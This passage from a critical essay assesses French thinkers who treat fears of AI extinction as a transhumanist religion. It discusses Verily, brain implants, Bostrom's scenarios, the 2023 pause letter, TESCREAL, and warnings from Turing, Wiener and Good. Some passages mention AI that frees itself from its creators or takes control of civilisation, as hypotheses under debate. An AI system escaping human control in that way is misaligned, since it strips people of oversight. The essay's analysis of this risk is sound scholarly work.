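Verily wanted to collect more data than Rey suggested. *The Project Baseline Health Study* (Arges, Assimes et al., 2020) lists tears, stool samples, sleep, household income, mood and self-control among the data researchers collected. Participants also agreed to share their medical records. But the study was much smaller than the figure he cites. It was to begin with intensive measurement of 2,500 people, and 2,502 enrolled, according to *Resting Heart Rate and Associations With Clinical Measures* (Feng, Short et al., 2024). All of them gave informed consent and received a small payment for their time and expenses. Feng and colleagues' result was useful, and about as modest as Rey expected. They compared the watch with an electrocardiogram in 875 participants and found that it overestimated resting heart rate by less than one beat per minute on average.

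Volunteers in a medical study can leave, so they are not yet monitored animals. Rey could reply that the study prepared the way for products, and the study's designers did plan to extend their registry to a far larger population, with less data on each person. *Surveillance-capitalist biopolitics*, a 2022 article, gives a similar account of Alphabet's motives: the group saw a lasting market in automated diagnosis, which requires data from very many patients, and made agreements with health providers to get that data.

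None of this requires anyone to believe in immortality. When Verily announced the study, it talked about risk factors for disease and did not promise that anyone would live for a thousand years. The example shows that a company had a reason to monitor people, but Rey also needs to show that transhumanist promises made people agree to be monitored. Monitoring also doesn't always make people anxious. A woman with diabetes may sleep better if a sensor will wake her when her blood sugar falls.

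Verily's later history fits Rey's account only in part. In October 2025 it launched Verily Me, an AI app that lets people share their health records with clinicians, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet's Verily Launching New AI Health App for Data Sharing* (2025). The app now offers an AI "companion" called Violet, according to Verily's *Our next chapter*. This is close to the system Rey described, one that watches and guides. But Rey expected Google to exploit the data itself, and in March 2026 Alphabet gave up its controlling stake. Verily raised 300 million dollars from several investors, including Alphabet, which remains a significant minority owner (Verily, 2026). Alphabet would have been less likely to give up control if it had expected monitoring everyone's health to soon become enormously profitable.

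### Implants and longer lives by 2026

Rey was wrong to list the direct connection of brains to machines among the ideas that come from taking the computer metaphor literally. Paralysed people had been moving cursors with signals from brain implants since the early 2000s. In January 2024, Elon Musk's company Neuralink implanted its device in Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed below the shoulders and could soon play chess on a computer by thinking about the moves. Two years later, about twenty people had the implant.

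These implants restore abilities that people have lost, so Besnier would count them as repairs. Their use also fits Rey's point, made in the debate after his lecture, that patients in worse condition have more reason to accept the risks that any operation on the body carries. Someone who can't move her hands may sensibly agree to brain surgery to control a computer, but someone who can use a mouse has much less reason to. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent.

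Rey's fear about maintenance has already come true for some patients. The American company Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave more than 350 blind people a limited form of sight. It ran into financial trouble around 2020 and stopped supporting the implants, so patients whose implants failed had trouble getting repairs. In Rey's story about the *gilets jaunes*, implants are switched off to silence dissent. A company running short of money is more likely than such a plot, and just as bad for a patient who goes blind again.

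Research on longevity has delivered less. Google founded Calico in 2013 to study ageing, but neither Calico nor anyone else has shown that a treatment slows ageing in humans. The drug rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice, but nobody has shown that it does the same for people. The longest-lived person on record is still Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122.

Rey found it obscene to promise an end to death just as life expectancy in the United States was falling. It fell from 78.9 years in 2014 to 78.6 in 2017, and then to 76.4 in 2021, during the pandemic. By 2024 it had recovered to 79.0, mostly because fewer people died of Covid-19 and drug overdoses. Ordinary public health thus added years to life expectancy, while longevity research had no effect. But to support his claim that talk of immortality diverts people from such work, Rey would have to show that they would otherwise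 have given it their money or attention.

Rey also dismissed forecasts of superintelligence and cyborgs. He said forecasters extend technological trends for decades and ignore the financial crises, climate change, and shortages of energy and materials that could interrupt them. To explain why, he cited the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote that a fund manager gains nothing by thinking about nuclear war, since it would leave no funds to manage. Rey's warning about shortages is reasonable, but AI kept improving through a pandemic and a chip shortage, and it now proves theorems that specialists had tried to prove for decades. Very capable AI has come closer since Rey gave his lecture without any similar progress towards immortality, and there is no reason to expect the two to succeed or fail together just because they appeal to the same Californians.

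### The danger of abstaining

Rey concedes that people may not be able to refuse these technologies, even if the large promises are empty and the small benefits aren't worth the dependence. A device that companies offer as an extra convenience can soon become a condition of taking part in society, as the credit card and the mobile phone did.

Competition makes refusal harder still. Rey gives the example of an athlete who takes drugs that will shorten his life. Suppose the drugs take five years off his life, but a professional career would lift him out of poverty and add ten. If his rivals are clean, doping can get him the career, and he gains five years overall. If they all take the drugs, they finish in much the same order as before and each dies five years sooner. An athlete who then stops will lose his place, even though they would all be better off if everyone stopped.

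Whole societies can face the same problem. Rey says even if technology no longer makes human life better, it is still the main source of power. Rifles and gunboats let Europeans colonise peoples who had been living quietly at home and who fought with bows and spears. He explains China's enthusiasm for technology by what the Chinese call the century of humiliation, when foreign powers dominated the country. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Mao declared that nobody could laugh at the country any more. The cyberneticist Kevin Warwick applies the same reasoning to augmentation, and warns that people who refuse it will become the chimpanzees of the future. Rey finds the argument brutal but doesn't dismiss it.

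This concession fits awkwardly with the theory of the lure. Rifles gave Europeans power because they worked. If an augmentation doesn't work, a country that abstains from it loses nothing. Warwick's threat therefore applies only to technologies that deliver an advantage, such as a drug that keeps soldiers alert. Even so, an empty promise can start a race if each side fears that the other will succeed. From the 1970s until 1995, American military and intelligence agencies funded research on psychics who claimed to see distant places, partly because they had heard that the Soviet Union was doing the same. The agencies kept funding it because they feared falling behind, although the psychics never produced dependable intelligence.

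Rey recommends having technology while knowing how to do without it, as a villager with a cow can do without a refrigerator. He apologises for ending with something so "desperately flat", but says he would rather be right and dull than brilliant and wrong. He draws on Dennis Meadows, who directed the MIT project behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. Meadows now thinks that violent shocks are unavoidable and that people should make their systems more robust instead of more efficient. Rey is warier of David Holmgren, an Australian specialist in sustainable farming who wants the collapse to come soon, while it would do less damage. Holmgren calculates that the banks would fail if a tenth of the people in rich countries halved their consumption and put half their assets into making their households and neighbourhoods more self-sufficient. Rey replies that most people depend too heavily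 on the system to want to hasten its fall.

Rey doesn't discuss how following his own advice could put an institution at a competitive disadvantage. A hospital that wants to be able to work without its computers must train staff to keep paper records and repeat the exercise every year. A rival that skips the training can treat more patients in every year without a breakdown. If small delays are enough to lose the race, the careful hospital may close before a breakdown in which its training would have helped. Rey's advice is safest where a regulator makes every competitor take the same precaution, for example by requiring all hospitals to have emergency generators.

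He says almost nothing about agreements of that kind, although his own example suggests them. Sports federations ban doping and test athletes, which catches only some cheats but makes it less dangerous to compete without drugs. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly continued its programme, so a country that relies on an agreement also needs a way to check that others are keeping it. Even an imperfect agreement gives people an alternative to joining the race or submitting to whoever wins it.

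Rey's rule is also hard to apply to devices inside the body. A person can leave her phone in a drawer for a week to find out whether she can manage without it, but she can't test a pacemaker that way, and she would be foolish to refuse one for that reason.

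## How talk of extinction comes to be read as religion

Transhumanists promise longer lives and stronger minds, so critics can easily compare them to preachers of salvation. People who warn that AI could end humanity make no such promise, so anyone who treats their warnings as part of the same creed has to explain how hope turned into fear. Besnier and Rey supply several steps of that explanation. In 2016, Sadin instead kept his religious vocabulary for people with something to sell, and dismissed the fear of extermination because it assumes machines would have a jealous rival's urge to destroy. His objection doesn't cover harm done without hatred, as when a builder drains a marsh for a road and kills the frogs living there.

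### Gnostics old and new

In his 2023 lecture, Besnier compares transhumanists with the gnostic sects of the first two Christian centuries. These sects believed that knowledge frees the spirit from a badly made material world, which they blamed on a clumsy or malevolent maker, the Demiurge. They hoped that knowledge would also prepare people to receive a good god, who would remake the world so that nobody would be born unfinished, sickly and mortal. Besnier recognises the same complaint in transhumanism and finds a religious component hard to miss. He presents the idea as worth exploring and quotes no transhumanist in support of it.

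Rey gave a fuller version in the debate after his 2019 lecture. The economist Philippe Chalmin compared the people who plan to watch the world's end from floating platforms with millenarian sects, which expect a few elect to survive, and asked where God came into it. Rey answered that transhumanists have a "manifestly" gnostic relation to the divine. He cited the expression "meat machine" for the brain, which he hears as disgust for the flesh, and the hope of moving the mind onto something that isn't organic.

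He admits, however, that the ancient gnostics had a very different aim. They wanted to free the spirit from matter, while the modern ones want to use technology to bring all matter under the spirit's control. When another listener asked whether transhumanism was a new religion, Rey said he didn't think so. He borrowed Hannah Arendt's reply to sociologists who called anything a religion if it served the same function as one. She said that she sometimes used the heel of her shoe to drive in a nail, but this didn't make the heel a hammer.

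The difference Rey admits weakens the comparison considerably. A gnostic who thought his body was a prison had no reason to want five hundred more years in it. People who hope to copy their minds onto computers fit the label better than people who want to be healthy at 120. *Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?*, a 2019 article in a French journal of moral theology, observes that critics often call transhumanists gnostics but rarely explain why. It tests the label against the philosopher Hans Jonas's account of gnosticism and concludes that transhumanism does recall religion but is hardly a gnosis. It suggests a different ancestor, Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot. Like Kurzweil, Joachim looked forward to a better time on Earth, and he expected an age of the Holy Spirit to begin within history.

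In his 2020 article, Rey considers the obvious objection that gnostics despised matter, while most modern scientists call themselves materialists. He replies that anyone who declares thought to be a purely material process is in fact an idealist, so thorough a one that he has stopped noticing. This reply makes the comparison impossible to refute, because it counts as gnostic both people who despise the body and people who think nothing else exists. But a neurologist may treat thoughts as events in the brain simply because she wants to stop her patients' seizures.

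Writers also apply the label "gnostic" so widely, to modernity and conspiracy theorists as well as Kurzweil, that it isn't very informative about any of them. Rey quotes the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought the growth of gnosticism was the essence of modernity as a whole. Morelle (2023) finds a gnostic longing to leave an already lost world at the centre of conspiracy theories.

Rey also has a theory of where the gnostic impulse comes from. A small child depends completely on adults and imagines that they can do anything, so it blames their ill will whenever it is hungry or in pain. To make sense of this, it divides each parent into a good one and a bad one. Following the American historian Christopher Lasch, Rey says the gnostics divided the world's creator in the same way. He adds that technology once made people more independent but now makes them as dependent as infants,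 and that they compensate with fantasies of unlimited power. If so, dialysis patients, who need a machine to stay alive, should have such fantasies more than other people, but Rey offers no evidence of that kind.

### The serpent and the forbidden fruit

Rey wrote the 2020 article for an issue on transhumanism and the Bible of the Jewish studies journal *Pardès*, and most of its theology concerns the serpent in Genesis. He doesn't know Hebrew, so he reads the story in Greek, Latin and French translations. God makes humans in his image, and Rey takes this as both a permanent fact about them and a call to resemble God, which they may or may not answer. Genesis then offers two ways of answering it.

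Rey regards the ban in Genesis on eating from a single tree as an extra gift. It deprives people of nothing, because the garden has plenty of other fruit, and it teaches them that their power includes the power not to act. For him, God never does more than wisdom and love recommend, whereas humans easily can, so they resemble God when they obey the ban and hold back.

The serpent proposes the other way. He describes God as a jealous ruler who forbids the fruit to protect his position, and tells the humans that eating it will make them like gods. According to Rey, the fruit had no special power, and the humans gained no knowledge from it and became slaves of sin. Rey says that transhumanists do the same on a smaller scale. They tell people that augmentation will make them gods, and those who believe it end up as monitored animals. This comparison restates his theory of the lure in biblical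 terms but adds no evidence for it.

The story of Adam and Eve fits promises of augmentation much better than warnings about AI. God tells Adam that he will die if he eats the fruit, and the serpent tells Eve that she won't. Someone who asks laboratories not to build a machine they may be able to build is repeating God's warning, and is also asking them to use the power not to act that Rey admires.

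### Threat "and/or" promise

The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia treated hope for the Singularity and fear of it as one belief, which he read as a modern gnosis in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). The book's publicity calls the idea a "new millenarianism" and describes it as a threat to humanity "and/or" the promise of a transhumanity. It mentions Bostrom among those who hold the idea, and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates among those worried by it.

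The "and/or" joins two attitudes, hope and fear, to one forecast, that machines will overtake people. Neither attitude affects whether the forecast is true. Two neighbours may both expect the river to flood this spring, one hoping it will water his fields and the other fearing for her cellar. If they are both wrong, someone still has to show it by studying the rainfall.

Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, build on Ganascia's book, including his charge that some of those who sound the alarm are arsonists posing as firefighters. They argue that forecasters borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics to make science fiction look scientific. They also point out that the forecasts rest on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and that components can't shrink forever.

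When a forecast date passes without the predicted event, that counts against the forecaster's method, but it counts against the forecast itself only if nothing like the event is on its way. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and 2023 passed without it, which seems to support the comparison of forecasters with millenarians. But in the same year that Leroux and Larivée wrote that existing AI could not generalise outside its own field, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

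*Le transhumanisme est-il soluble dans la religion ?* notes that religious interpretations of transhumanism, which calls itself rationalist, come from transhumanists themselves as well as from sociologists, historians and theologians. The critics' comparison with religion is therefore a fair description of some transhumanists, but someone who fears AI without being a transhumanist hasn't accepted it.

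### Extinction or posthumanity

Rey makes the clearest attempt to connect transhumanism's promise of salvation with the threat of extinction. In the lecture he says that transhumanists make their marvellous promises against a background of existential threat, and his evidence is a paper by Bostrom. According to Rey, Bostrom describes four possible futures and thinks two of them become less likely the further ahead one looks, which leaves only extinction or posthumanity. Transhumanism then becomes the only way to escape extinction, rather than a promise of fulfilment. Rey calls this "technological survivalism", and says in the debate that Bostrom tells humanity to "transhumanise" or disappear.

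*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level.

Rey is also right that Bostrom expects time to work against the middle two. Suppose each cycle of collapse and recovery has a 5 per cent chance of ending the pattern, either because everyone dies or because the survivors break through to something new. The chance that the pattern is still going after *n* cycles is 0.95^*n*, which is about 60 per cent after ten cycles and 0.6 per cent after a hundred. Bostrom allows an exception if the chance of an ending shrinks quickly enough from one cycle to the next. For example, if it is 1/4 in the first cycle, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the pattern has an even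 chance of lasting for ever:

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

Bostrom thinks a plateau could last somewhat longer than a series of collapses, for instance under a very stable government with extensive surveillance powers. Choosing a plateau would require every country to give up further development permanently, and he, like Rey, doubts that they would.

But the word "posthumanity" in the paper doesn't mean what Rey's audience would have understood by it. Bostrom counts a condition as posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

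- a population of more than a trillion people
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large share of people with mental abilities far above today's human maximum (more than two standard deviations)
- almost complete control by most people, most of the time, over what their senses receive
- psychological suffering that has become rare
- any other change as large or as deep as one of these

Bostrom says explicitly that the definition doesn't require anyone to modify human nature. At a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, today's eight billion people would become a trillion in just under 500 years, and they would need somewhere to live but no implants. His conclusion is closer to "over a very long time, humanity will either die out or live very differently" than to "transhumanise or disappear". It is also a forecast, and the paper doesn't recommend augmentation as a way to escape extinction.

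Bostrom expects the worst dangers to come from new technology, including engineered viruses and superintelligent machines, whereas survivalists don't usually see their own means of survival as the main threat. Some passages do fit Rey's reading. Bostrom says one might argue that the next few centuries are a critical phase, and that a civilisation which survived the creation of superintelligence could be much safer afterwards, with superintelligent planning and colonies in space. A time of trial followed by long security is a familiar religious pattern. Bostrom also says that a posthuman civilisation could fall back into the human condition, which fits that pattern less well.

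Besnier describes an attitude similar to the survivalism that Rey criticises. He says transhumanists tend to be libertarians with an every-man-for-himself outlook, who believe that the worst is coming and that individuals must make their own arrangements. This may be true of people who buy remote farmland, but Bostrom is concerned with the species. He describes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity later recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", though he adds that perhaps we should regard both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters simply as unimaginably bad. Rey complains that transhumanists care only about individuals, but this passage better supports the complaint that Bostrom cares too little about them.

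Besnier could also object to Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster as an event that destroys "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limits its potential for desirable development. If machines replaced every human being and then flourished, the definition might not count that as a disaster. Bostrom even notes that a species can go extinct by turning into another. AI safety researchers who say that everyone could die plainly mean something bad for people, but Bostrom's wording allows for the successor Besnier fears.

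### A substitute for collapse

Rey thinks talk of a Singularity expresses a correct intuition that the world as people know it won't last much longer. In his view, Kurzweil acknowledges this feeling but replaces the ecological and economic collapses that really threaten with an imaginary rupture. Even a disturbing Singularity can be more comforting to think about than these collapses, because it assumes that the economy will keep running.

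Rey takes his idea of the end from Günther Anders, who thought that epochs stopped following one another in 1945. Since the atomic bomb, Anders wrote, people have been living in a "reprieve", a last period before a possible end. Rey thinks this uncertainty about whether there will be a future is typical of the present age. In his view, it is why transhumanists, who expected endless progress in the 1930s, are now looking for a way out.

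Bostrom doesn't fit the theory of substitution well, because he discusses collapse at some length, and also discusses *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report which Rey relies on. But he dismisses the report too quickly. He says it predicted collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s, but its standard scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century.

He is also brisk about climate change. He cites an estimate that unchecked warming would reduce welfare as much as a permanent cut of 5 to 20 per cent in consumption per person, and compares this with the growth of about 860 per cent in world income per person during the twentieth century. Growth of that size multiplies income by 9.6. If it happened again and warming reduced the result by a fifth, people would still be 7.7 times as rich as before. The arithmetic is correct, but Rey's criticism is sound on this point, because the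 argument assumes that growth will continue, which Rey doubts.

But the theory of substitution is a claim about motives, and it could easily apply in reverse. A person who has spent thirty years preparing for oil shortages might dismiss AI because she has no room for another catastrophe. Researchers could test whether people who worry about AI worry less about the climate than similar people do. If they worry about both, fear of AI isn't a substitute. Even if it were one for most people, climate change and dangerous AI could both be real.

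### Engineers who want to be surprised

In his lecture, Besnier links doom to a change in what engineers want. He credits Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher known for his work on catastrophes, with noticing this change. Descartes hoped that knowledge would make people masters of nature, but according to Besnier, a "principle of non-mastery" has since replaced that hope. On this account, today's engineer wants to be surprised by what he makes, and gives up control by choice rather than through weakness. Besnier fears that this principle serves as an excuse for a "soft religiosity", in which people who have lost confidence in humans accept that control is slipping away. Rey similarly describes technology as a power to which transhumanists surrender, as well as one they use to impose their will.

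Claude Habib, a literary scholar in Besnier's audience, also found it ironic that engineers accept an algorithm's inner workings as a mystery, yet describe the human mind as a simple system of stimulus and response.

Besnier has a point, since developers have to test a language model after training to discover what it can do, and some of them surely enjoy the discovery. But people can want surprising results without wanting to lose control, as a chemist may hope for an unexpected reaction and still work behind a safety screen. Developers would also lack control without wanting to lose it, because even a timid engineer who trains a large model can't work out its rules from its internal numbers. If engineers want to lose control, someone has to change their minds, but if their methods leave them without it, they need better methods or a reason to wait.

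### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. Besnier discussed ChatGPT in his lecture two months later, but mentioned neither the letter nor Bostrom. Other French-language writers responded to the letter directly. Koenig, a philosopher and essayist, wrote in a 2023 newspaper column that the letter's signers mainly feared an AI with "a form of consciousness", which would let it free itself from its creators and eventually destroy all life on Earth. He called this an old fantasy from science fiction.

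Koenig traces the fear to Bostrom and Max Tegmark, calling both astrophysicists with a taste for extreme scenarios. Tegmark is a physicist who has worked on cosmology, but Bostrom is a philosopher. Koenig bases his argument against them on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's view that people can give things meaning and make decisions because they have living bodies to keep in balance. He concludes that a superintelligence without a body would have no purposes, so it could want neither good nor evil. He calls Bostrom and Tegmark "the new dualists", who believe that mind is all-powerful. This criticism resembles the charge of gnosticism, but it refers to Descartes's separation of mind and body.

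The letter doesn't mention consciousness. Its signers asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They also asked whether people should automate every job, develop "nonhuman minds" that might one day outnumber and replace them, risk losing control of their civilisation, or let machines fill their news with propaganda and untruth. The word "minds" may have misled Koenig. But a program can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as a chess program does when it tries to checkmate its opponent. Even if a program without a body would have no goals of its own, a developer can give it one.

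Koenig himself fears that generative AI will destroy the idea of truth, because it produces text that nobody can trace to a source. He compares it to a nuclear bomb for the mind and wants governments to intervene quickly. The signers' first question was also about untruth, and they had asked governments to impose a pause if laboratories refused one. Koenig assumed that they believed in conscious machines, and so did not realise how close his views were to theirs.

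The Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity made a better case against the letter in *Moratoire artificiel* (2023). He grants that AI brings dangers, including discrimination and a loss of control, but calls the letter an exercise in alarmism. He compares it with a British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. He says a pause might also drive research into secrecy, and he doubts that competing states would ever enforce one. He also asks how a threat can be so grave if six months are enough to deal with it. The signers answered that laboratories and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules. That answer is coherent, but six months was very little time to reach such an agreement, and the large laboratories didn't pause.

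Innerarity also objects that it is unscientific to treat a particular future as inevitable. The objection applies to Laurent Alexandre, who tells people to board the train or become chimpanzees, but not to people who ask for a pause, since they would have no reason to ask if they thought nobody could change the outcome.

### What a likeness to religion can prove

A critic who traces the fear of AI to a longing for salvation is making a debunking argument, which claims that a belief is unjustified because of how people came to hold it. Such an argument succeeds against a person who has no other reason for the belief, such as a man who expects the Singularity in 2045 only because he can't bear to die. The critic still has to answer anyone who also has an argument about computers.

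Critics have used this method on Rey. He says that the philosopher Michel Serres would have dismissed Anders as a grumpy grandfather, and that Alexandre would blame an old man's impotence. He replies that many video games are set in a twilight world, although the people who design and play them are young. This shows that young people share Anders's mood, not that the mood is justified, but Rey is right to look for evidence that doesn't depend on Anders's age. Critics have also called Rey a Cassandra. He answers that Cassandra's predictions came true because her fellow citizens wouldn't listen.

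Warnings about nuclear war have the same religious form. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers issued a manifesto against the hydrogen bomb. They told people that they could reach "a new Paradise" if they remembered their humanity, and that otherwise they risked "universal death". That choice is even starker than the one Rey finds in Bostrom, yet Russell was a famous atheist, and the bombs could destroy cities whatever language he used to warn about them. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists machine intelligence alongside nuclear holocaust, so a critic who rejects one because of the warning's tone would have to reject the other.

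Climate warnings also speak of guilt, sacrifice and a last chance, and their opponents have often called environmentalism a religion. Rey's prediction of collapse would be just as open to the charge. Climate scientists can answer it with measurements. The projections that Bostrom quotes run from 1.8 degrees of warming by the end of the century (range 1.1 to 2.9) to 4.0 degrees (range 2.4 to 6.4). Unlike most prophecies, these projections come with margins of error, and anyone can help check them by measuring temperatures.

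The people cited in Bostrom's paper as warning of extinction had much less evidence. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries. The astronomer Martin Rees put the odds of present civilisation surviving this century at no better than even, though Bostrom describes this as an estimate for humanity. Bostrom had suggested that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and he concedes that scholars who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it. When there is so little evidence, temperament and upbringing can easily influence a forecast. The likeness to religion is therefore a good reason to ask the forecaster for his reasoning, and to be suspicious if he has none.

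The comparison with religion can also tell a critic what to look for. In October 1844, many thousands of Americans waited for Christ to return on a day that followers of the preacher William Miller had calculated from the Book of Daniel. When nothing happened, some concluded that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. Someone who explains away a failed prediction like this is no longer forecasting. But a forecaster who says beforehand what would change his mind, and changes it when that happens, isn't behaving like a Millerite, even if his predictions sound apocalyptic.

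The long record of false prophecies is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. A warning can also turn out false because people heeded it. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but the inhabitants repent and God spares the city. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to phase out the gases from 1987, and the worst damage was avoided. Someone who judged the chemists by their tone might now class them with Miller, but measurements in Antarctica had already shown that chlorine from the gases was destroying ozone.

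## How far AI safety descends from transhumanism

Critics who treat warnings about AI as part of the Californian creed can also point to history. Some of the first people to work full time on the dangers of superintelligence were transhumanists, and one of them introduced the term "existential risk". If the fear of AI grew out of transhumanism, objections to transhumanism might also apply to that fear.

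### The Extropians and Bostrom

Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later the Extropy Institute. *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme* (Dounot, 2020), a hostile history, says his manifesto began with the principle of "perpetual progress". More wanted people to live indefinitely and to remove every political, cultural, biological and psychological limit on what they could become. His followers argued on an email list about digital money, thinking machines and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Contributors in the 1990s included Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an American teenager and now the best-known person to predict that AI will kill everyone.

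Bostrom wanted a more academic transhumanist movement than Max More's, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. The association started its own journal, which published his 2002 paper on existential risks. This connection is the strongest evidence that AI safety descends from transhumanism.

At Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute studied both human enhancement and how humanity might end. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI risk to a much larger public. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020 and closed it in April 2024, by which time people could make a career in AI safety without meeting a transhumanist.

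### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky at first wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which set out to build a self-improving machine. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he decided this was a mistake, because a machine could be excellent at reaching goals without having any reason to adopt goals that people would like. His institute turned to making AI safe, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

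Peter Thiel, the investor whom Rey quotes on nuclear war, gave the institute more than a million dollars from the mid-2000s onward. He also helped launch its Singularity Summit, a conference where both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky spoke. People who feared superintelligence also helped finance DeepMind, an AI company that wanted to build it. Its founders met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first investors.

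The old allies have since fallen out. In lectures in 2025, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wants to stop all science, and he gave Yudkowsky as an example. Kurzweil declined to sign the 2023 pause letter, and More has written against "AI doomerism". You can't tell from someone's past membership of the Extropians' email list whether he wants AI development to stop or speed up.

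### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make the most ambitious claim of descent. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. It covers seven sets of ideas:

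- transhumanism
- extropianism, More's version of it
- singularitarianism, the effort to bring about a Singularity
- cosmism, the hope of spreading through the universe and remaking it
- rationalism, here the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to find out how money and time can do the most good
- longtermism, the view that the effect of our actions on the far future is a leading moral priority

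In their 2024 article, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work, come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that the eugenicists' prejudices, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, are still widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people talk about "safety" to avoid being held accountable.

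Some of the historical record supports the essayists. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for a racist message about intelligence that he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. These facts are good reasons to look closely at what Huxley and Bostrom wrote about improving people, but they are little evidence of whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

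Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the seven a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. It isn't very informative about people's views on extinction, because it covers both those who want to build AGI quickly and those who want a treaty against it. The educational group Globaia notes in its outline of the article that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that the article's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. Even if that claim is true, it explains why some people build AGI but doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

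Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, and to stop trying to build a system that seems to know everything. Yudkowsky could endorse that recommendation, although his main fear is that AI will kill everyone, while they are more concerned about discrimination and concentrated power.

### Warnings from outside the movement

The warning that machines could supplant humans is older than the transhumanist movement. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage. He referred to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which a people destroy their machines for fear of being supplanted.

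In the journal *Science* in 1960, Norbert Wiener gave a reason for the fear. A machine may act too fast for people to interfere once they have started it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. AI researchers now call this the alignment problem. Wiener recalled a story in which a couple wish on a magic monkey's paw for two hundred pounds and receive the money as compensation for their son's death.

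I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added another step in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought human survival depended on building it early. Like Yudkowsky, he moved from hope to fear, though more slowly. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

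Organised transhumanism did not exist when Turing, Wiener and Good published these warnings. They mostly influenced it, since Vinge drew on Good for his 1993 lecture on the Singularity, and the Extropians read Vinge. Wiener fits this account less neatly, because he also wrote, in a passage Rey cites, that people must change themselves to suit the world they have made. In *A French History of Transhumanism*, Deprez names cybernetics, Wiener's field, among the influences that More leaves out of his account of his own movement. Transhumanists and AI safety researchers therefore share some intellectual sources, and transhumanists developed and passed on a warning they had inherited.

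Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has revived Wiener's argument since 2014. He warns that a very capable system may do exactly what people ask and still not give them what they wanted. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, raised the alarm in 2023. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and said he had previously thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more. Bengio estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The third winner of the award, Yann LeCun, thinks such fears are badly mistaken.

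None of these scientists came to AI through transhumanism, but they were exposed to its ideas. Russell discusses Bostrom's arguments at length in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). By the time Hinton and Bengio spoke publicly about existential risk from AI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky had spent years making the subject familiar.

### The French past of the word

Transhumanism's history is also less Californian than its critics tend to assume. Jean Coutrot presented a "précis of transhumanism" in May 1939 at Pontigny, where French intellectuals met for discussions. Dounot has found only one earlier use of the word, in a 1900 philosophical journal that doesn't define it. Coutrot wanted people to direct and speed up their own evolution towards "higher human types". He called the word indispensable in a letter to Alexis Carrel, a Nobel Prize-winning doctor and eugenicist. He also knew the novelist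 Aldous Huxley, whose brother Julian was using the word by 1951.

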